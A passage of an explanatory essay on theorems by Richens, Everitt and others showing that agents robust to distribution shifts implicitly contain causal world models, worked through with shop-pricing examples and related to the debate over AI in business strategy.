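The owner's choices differ between the two columns, so they contain information that the records lack, even if she has never thought about causes. Richens and Everitt use the same method in their proof. They find the mixtures of changes at which the best decision flips, and calculate one unknown probability from each. They start with the direct causes of the agent's payoff, then move on to the causes of those causes. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent can control its payoff despite disturbances only if it takes into account whatever influences the payoff, and whatever influences those influences.

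### What the theorems say

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The graph must include all common causes of its variables, though the agent need not observe them.

A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores every other variable. It might fix the rival's price at 4, or add 1 to whatever the rival would have charged. A mixture picks one of several local interventions at random, as the official did. The theorems concern agents that cope with every mixture of local interventions on the environment, including changes that hide some of what the agent normally sees. They also make two assumptions about the task:

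- The agent's decision affects its payoff directly, but does not influence anything else that affects the payoff.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment.

The first theorem is that, for almost all such tasks, the agent's optimal policies under these mixtures determine the causal graph and all its probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff.

The second theorem allows the agent to make mistakes. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible one under the same change. If regret never exceeds δ, the policies determine an approximate model. The error in each probability is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small compared with the best expected payoff. The recovered graph may lack arrows for weak causal effects, but it contains no false arrows.

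In the hiring example, suppose the owner's regret is never more than 1 a day. After an ordered sale, she might switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the observer can only tell that the chance of a busy street is between 73% and 89%. If her regret is at most 0.5, the range narrows to 76–84%. If sales raised the chance of a busy street only from 54% to 56%, the observer might not be able to detect the effect from her choices with either limit on regret.

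The third theorem is the converse. An agent with an accurate causal model can find the best policy for any payoff that depends on the model's variables, under local interventions and more general ones. Small errors in the model cause proportionally small regret.

"Almost all" excludes tasks that depend on an exact coincidence. For example, a variable may change how widely sales vary without changing their average, so it never affects the best choice and cannot be inferred from the agent's policy. If the probabilities and payoffs were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, such a task would have probability zero. But in a game, the players choose some of these probabilities. At a mixed equilibrium, each player makes the other exactly indifferent between moves, which would almost never happen by chance. Such coincidences don't necessarily break the theorem, but they make "almost all"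 less reassuring in competition.

### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which influenced the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. The algorithm's only inputs were the agent's payoffs, the list of variables, and the agent's decisions under different interventions. Its task was to infer which variable influenced the other.

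The simulated agents made the better of two decisions unless the worse one's regret was also within a set limit, in which case they chose between them at random. When this limit was 30% of the difference in expected payoff between the two, the algorithm still found the right direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

The result shows that the method works even when agents are fairly careless, at least in very small environments. It doesn't show whether agents that learn from experience acquire causal knowledge, because the researchers calculated the agents' decisions from the true model.

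### Which changes a competitor has to survive

The theorems require an agent to cope with far more changes than a rival can cause. A rival can change its own prices, but not the weather or its customers' incomes. If only the rival's pricing rule can change, and a shop always learns the new rule, the shop needs to know how customers respond to the two prices, but not why. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to still have some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

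Rivals can also act in ways that can't be described as interventions on the existing variables. If the rival starts a home delivery service, the market gains a variable that the shop's model lacks. Richens and Everitt give a change in the set of variables as an example of a shift that is not naturally an intervention. An agent could therefore handle every possible change in prices and still be unprepared for the new delivery service.

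The argument also depends on how much regret a robust agent may have. If the shop has records only from the period when its rival matched its prices, three demand equations fit those records equally well, but they recommend different prices once the rival fixes its price at 4.5.

| Demand equation | Best price against 4.5 | Takings at that price | Takings at a price of 4.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − p | 6 | 36 | 33.5 |
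| 12 − 2p + r | 4.125 | 34.0 | 33.9 |
| 12 − 3p + 2r | 3.5 | 36.75 | 34.3 |

No learning method can find the best price from these records, because the records do not contain the answer. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that if the available data cannot determine the causal relations, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under all the interventions in the theorems. This may be the most useful consequence of their work for a business, since it identifies cases where a better algorithm cannot replace an experiment.

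But a price of about 4.41 loses at most 2.5 a week, or 7%, whichever equation is right. An owner who would accept that loss needs to know which equations are possible, but not which one is right.

### When the shop's price moves the rival's price

The official's orders affected the street, but the owner's decision to hire an assistant did not. Setting a price differs from hiring if the rival responds, because the shop's price then affects its takings partly through the rival's price. The theorems assume that the agent's decision has no such indirect effect, so they exclude the decisions that matter most in competition. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to these cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

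Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Mediation is their term for an action that affects the payoff through the environment. A workshop paper by the same researchers, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives an algorithm. To use it, the analyst needs the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions and must know in advance which variables the decision affects directly, and how.

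For a shop whose rival responds within the hour, the rival's response is one of these direct effects, so the analyst has to supply the fact a strategist would most like to discover. When decisions are made in sequence, however, the analyst need not know how a decision affects the next period. If the rival responds a week later, the algorithm can recover that response, provided the rules stay the same from week to week. Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate the problem of changing rules with a farm. Irrigation appears to have no effect on soil moisture in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated, but it does have an effect in the dry season.

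The workshop paper also covers settings with several agents, where one robust agent's policies can be enough to recover the whole causal model. An analyst can then use the model to work out the best policies for the other agents. But the algorithm that recovers the model treats every other agent's policy as fixed, so it does not cover a rival who learns of an intervention and chooses a new policy, which is the situation that causal games describe. The argument therefore still lacks a theorem for rivals who adapt in this way, the kind a strategist is most likely to face.

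### Changes that nobody announces

The official announced his plan to the owner, and in the theorems the agent also knows which change has occurred before it decides. This makes the agent's task easier, but it does not weaken the claim that a causal model is necessary, because an agent that could cope without the announcement could also cope with it by ignoring it.

The assumption matters more for the claim that a causal model is sufficient. When the rival cut its price from 8 to 4.25, the shop could not tell from its own sales whether the rival had cut its price or demand had fallen by 3.75 with the rival still at 8. A shop that cannot see the rival's price could charge 6 for a while to find out. A best-responding rival would then raise its price to 4.5, and the shop would sell 4.5 units a week. If demand had fallen instead, the shop would sell 4.25. If weekly sales vary randomly with a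 standard deviation of 1, this difference of 0.25 would take 64 weeks to reach twice its standard error.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that can act in the meantime. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. The planner assigns a probability to each combination of current state and possible change, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. The paper proves that the value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard POMDP planning methods rely on. But the shop would still have to think of the possible changes before the planner could assign them probabilities.

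### What it means to have a model

Richens and Everitt call the agent's policies informationally equivalent to a causal model, which means that anyone with one can calculate the other. The equivalence doesn't establish how the agent makes its decisions. The owner could decide by consulting a printed table that lists the best choice for every announcement the official might make. The table would imply an 80% chance of a busy street after an ordered sale, even though that number appears nowhere in it.

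The theorem shows only that if an agent is robust to all these changes, its policies contain the causal information, however the agent acquired them. Designers therefore do not have to build a causal graph into an agent to make it robust. The theorem also does not guarantee that ordinary training will produce a robust agent.

### World models and long-term goals

A related theorem covers agents whose actions change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of subgoals. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to this depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The researchers show how to estimate from its policy the probability P of moving from one state to another after a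 given action. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a rival responds to an undercut with a price war 70% of the time, and the agent has to undercut it ten times. The agent chooses its bet by the price it charges on the first day. Charging 4 succeeds if there are at most k price wars, and charging 5 succeeds if there are more than k. When k is 6, charging 4 succeeds 35% of the time, so the best agent charges 5. When k is 7, charging 4 succeeds 62% of the time, so it charges 4. The agent's switch between 6 and 7 shows that the probability of a price war is roughly 70%.

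Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If it can handle goals of depth 51, the error is at most 0.11. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but on goals of depth 5,001, the error is even smaller, at most 0.03. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a price war has a probability of 1% and the agent handles goals of depth 51 with 90% of the best success rate, the error can be as large as 0.021. That is about twice the true probability, so the agent's model might give price wars no probability at all.

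The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent need not contain any information about these probabilities, because the agent can identify the action most likely to work without estimating how likely it is to work.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem's conditions may therefore be stricter than necessary, though the environment was small.

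*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize and to partially observed environments. Randomizing matters in competition because equilibrium play often requires it. For these agents, the theorem requires δ to be below ½, and the error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The paper also reduces the number of goals the agent must be able to handle.

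But both theorems assume that the environment is stationary. In a market, the probabilities they recover reflect the rival's current policy, so a model learned while the rival was matching would predict wrongly once the rival stopped. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, because a model of what follows each action generally does not show how variables influence one another at the same moment. Their theorem extends the argument to long-term planning, but not to robustness against a rival who changes.

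### Protection without a model of the rival

The strongest objection is that an equilibrium player in a two-player zero-sum game is safe against every opponent without modeling any of them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the player only needs to choose each move at random with equal probability.

This does not contradict the theorems, because safety and low regret are different standards. Against someone who always plays rock, the even mix earns 0 while paper would earn 1, so by the theorems' standard the player has a regret of 1 in every round. The even mix also stays the same whatever the opponent does, so it contains no information about the opponent.

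Whether a robust agent needs a causal model depends on what the agent is meant to achieve. A player who only wants to avoid losses in a two-player zero-sum game needs to know the rules and calculate an equilibrium. Knowing the rules is a form of causal knowledge, because they determine the outcome of each pair of moves. But a player who also wants to take full advantage of weak opponents has to predict how they will play.

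A no-regret learner doesn't even need to know the rules, because it learns from its rewards. Its guarantee covers its average performance over many rounds. Richens and Everitt instead require the agent to do well immediately after a change, without retraining. An agent that has time to relearn after each change does not have to meet that standard.

In the market with two shops, even a fixed price can do well. Suppose the first shop always charges 4.

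| Rival's price | Shop earns at 4 | Most it could earn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 18 |
| 2 | 24 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 40 | 40.5 |
| 8 | 48 | 50 |

The shop is never more than 2 below its best response, although it has no information about the rival. Knowing the rival's price would help it little in this market, because takings barely change near the best price.

The table also shows that a shop can have low regret and still earn little. If the rival gives its goods away, the shop earns 16 instead of 32, and no price would have earned it more than 18. The fixed price also gives up what the shop could gain by influencing its rival. Charging 30/7 against a best-responding rival would earn 0.14 more a week, and cooperating at 6 would earn 4 more. An ordinary no-regret learner misses such gains too, as the tit-for-tat example showed.

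These methods fail completely under some changes. If a new road cut the 12 in the demand equation to 4 while the rival still charged 4, the shop would sell nothing at a price of 4, although it could earn 8 by charging 2. A learner would eventually find the better price, but it would lose money while learning.

A regret guarantee also applies only to the score the learner receives. If the score is units sold, a no-regret learner will give the goods away, as the owner's pricing program did, and still have low regret.

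### The dispute over AI and business strategy

Management scholars disagree about whether AI systems can reason about causes well enough to choose a firm's strategy. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in the journal *Strategy Science* in 2024 that they cannot. In their account, AI predicts from past data and mostly imitates it, while people form theories about how the world could work and test them with experiments. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. The evidence at the time seemed to be against it, but people who believed it was possible worked out which problems they had to solve.

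Work in the same journal supports both sides. Felipe Csaszar and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models could generate and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, the 2026 paper on self-confirming equilibria, leaves a role for managers because they can think of business models the agents have not considered.

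The theorems count against one part of Felin and Holweg's argument because they apply to any agent that meets their conditions, however it learned. Learning from data therefore cannot by itself rule out causal knowledge. A system can also learn from the results of its own actions, as a pricing program does when it experiments. But the theorems do not show that any existing system is robust enough to meet the conditions. They also take the list of variables as given, so they do not bear on the claim that people are better at thinking of new ones. The study by Csaszar and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because writing a convincing plan is different from adjusting it when a rival responds.

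Direct tests of causal knowledge have given mixed results. Richens and Everitt report that by 2023 language models had the best scores on causal reasoning benchmarks, but that researchers disagreed about how the models achieved them. A model may have read the answers in its training text, which contains many statements about cause and effect.

Experiments on smaller networks avoid this problem. Richens and Everitt describe a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It had formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to fit the new position. In 2025, however, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a network that had learned to predict the orbits of planets. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, it did not apply Newton's laws. It seemed to have learned rules of thumb that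 worked for orbits but little else.

The proof by Richens and Everitt suggests a more direct test for language models. A researcher could invent a market that appears in no training text, let the model learn from its records and experiments, and then tell the model that the market will change in certain ways with stated probabilities. The probabilities at which the model's decisions switch would show which causal relations it had learned, and how accurately. To test strategy as well, the researcher would have to let the rivals hear the announcements and choose new policies.
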